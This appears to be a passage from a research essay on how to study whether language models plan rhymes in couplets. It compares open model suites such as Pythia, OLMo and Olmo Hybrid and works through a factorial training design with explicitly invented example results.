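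Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, both from the Allen Institute for AI, are the best-matched pair of models at a useful size. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use local attention, and the rest use global attention. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the local attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, and kept the global ones. They also trained smaller transformer, recurrent and hybrid models on identical text. The table compares these models with other possible suites.

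| Models | What stays the same | What varies | Able to show planning in couplets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Transformer design, tokenizer, text and its order | Size, up to 12B | Uncertain, even at the largest sizes |
| PolyPythias | Transformer design, tokenizer and text, at each size from 14M to 410M | Random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the text | Unlikely |
| Mamba and Pythia | Tokenizer and text | Architecture, up to 2.8B | Uncertain |
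| OLMo 2 1B checkpoints | Architecture, size and source of text | Amount of training | Uncertain, and unlikely early in training |
| Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B | Nearly all pretraining choices | Three quarters of the layers | Probably, though untested |
| Small models by Merrill and colleagues | Text and training settings | Architecture, size (60M to 1B) and amount of text | Unlikely for most |

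Pythia and Mamba were both trained on about 300 billion tokens of the Pile, less than a sixth as many tokens as Gemma 3 1B. Even Gemma 3 1B switched to the new rhyme only 37% of the time when Ma and Rui changed the last word. The PolyPythias models are smaller than Qwen3 0.6B, which already rhymes too rarely to test. They could still be useful if researchers fine-tuned each copy on couplets and checked whether the rhyme site depends on the seed.

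Researchers could use open checkpoints to test whether a planning site appears before or after a model learns to rhyme. But Li and Subramani found that OLMo 2 1B was close to chance on their tasks for most of its pretraining, which made the importance of its circuits hard to interpret. The larger OLMo models are more promising. Their training text is public, so researchers could count how much rhymed verse it contains, which they can't do for Gemma.

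The two 7B Olmo models don't match perfectly. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and 30 attention heads per layer, while Olmo 3 has 6.8 billion and 32. Their training differs more in the later stages, where the mixture of text is slightly different and one batch size is twice the other. The versions from the end of pretraining are therefore the fairest to compare.

The hybrid also learned faster, matching Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. If it planned further ahead after the same amount of training, this might be only because it had learned more from its text. Researchers could separate this effect from a direct effect of architecture by comparing the models twice, once after equal numbers of training tokens and once at equal ability, using an earlier checkpoint of the hybrid for the second comparison.

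The smaller models from Merrill and colleagues come close to the ideal design, with three architectures at seven sizes and five amounts of training text. However, even the 1B models were trained on at most about 160 billion tokens. The researchers also kept the width and the number of layers and heads the same across architectures, so the parameter counts differ slightly. They didn't test any of their models for planning.

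Researchers can instead test many released models and estimate each property's influence statistically. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested whether 41 open models could work out where a story's character would look for an object that someone had moved. Parameter count, training token count and instruction tuning together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. Only parameter count had a clear effect, about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase.

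Researchers could use a similar analysis to look for patterns in planning, and it would take few resources. But the 41 models come from five families, and models in a family share much of their design and training text, so for those two factors the sample is closer to five observations than to 41. The analysis also included the amount of training text but not its content, so it couldn't have detected an effect of verse in that text.

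### Training models for the purpose

The most reliable approach is a factorial experiment, in which researchers train a model for every combination of architecture, size and training corpus they want to test. Two of each make eight combinations, and training each combination with three random seeds takes 24 runs.

One architecture could use global attention in every layer, and the other could use five local layers for every global one, as Gemma 3 does. The sizes could be 1 and 9 billion parameters. Both corpora would have 200 billion tokens, but one would contain rhymed verse in place of some of the prose. The tokenizer and training settings would stay the same. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, the 24 runs would require

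$$12\times 6\times(2\times10^{11})\times(10^9+9\times10^9)\approx 1.4\times10^{23}$$

operations, about a third of the estimate for Gemma 2 9B alone.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Each is the average of *E* at the line break over three seeds.

| Architecture | 1B, no verse | 1B, verse | 9B, no verse | 9B, verse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global attention only | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
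| Mostly local attention | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The main effect of a factor is the average of the four cells at one setting minus the average of the four cells at the other:

$$\text{architecture}=\frac{0.04+0.06+0.08+0.38}{4}-\frac{0.02+0.04+0.06+0.32}{4}=0.03$$

$$\text{size}=\frac{0.06+0.32+0.08+0.38}{4}-\frac{0.02+0.04+0.04+0.06}{4}=0.17$$

$$\text{corpus}=\frac{0.04+0.32+0.06+0.38}{4}-\frac{0.02+0.06+0.04+0.08}{4}=0.15$$

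An interaction measures whether the effect of one factor depends on another. Here, adding verse raises *E* by 0.28 on average in the 9B models but by only 0.02 in the 1B models:

$$\frac{(0.32-0.06)+(0.38-0.08)}{2}-\frac{(0.04-0.02)+(0.06-0.04)}{2}=0.26$$

In this invented case, size and verse each have little effect without the other, so the two main effects alone would be misleading. Such an interaction could explain why a site appears only in the larger models of some families.

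The variation between seeds shows how much of this could be chance. If runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 0.06, the 95% margin of error is about 0.05 for each main effect and 0.10 for the interaction. The effects of size and corpus and their interaction would all be clearly different from zero, while the architecture effect, estimated at 0.03, could easily be zero.

Suppose that only two of these models were public, the 9B model with mostly local attention that was trained with verse (0.38) and the 9B model with global attention that was trained without it (0.06). They are the same size, so an observer who knew their designs but not their training text might attribute the whole 0.32 difference to local attention. The actual effect of local attention in the 9B models is 0.02 without verse and 0.06 with it. Comparisons of Gemma 3 27B with Qwen3 32B carry the same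 risk, because their training text is mostly unknown.

Three seeds may be too few if a site is either present or absent. If a combination produced a site in a third of runs, all three runs would lack it about 30% of the time. Researchers should therefore publish the result for every run as well as the averages, and add seeds where the runs disagree.

Larger models also take more computation to train on the same text, so this design can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of training compute. Training a few 1B models on nine times as much text would help, because each would use as much computation as a 9B model trained on the original amount.

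The biggest risk is that none of the models rhymes well enough to test. Gemma 2 9B learned from 8 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as this example uses. It would be sensible to start by training one 9B model on the corpus that includes verse, and to use more text if that model can't rhyme. If it rhymes well but has no line-break site, distillation would be the next factor to try, since Google used it to train both of the open models that have a clear site.
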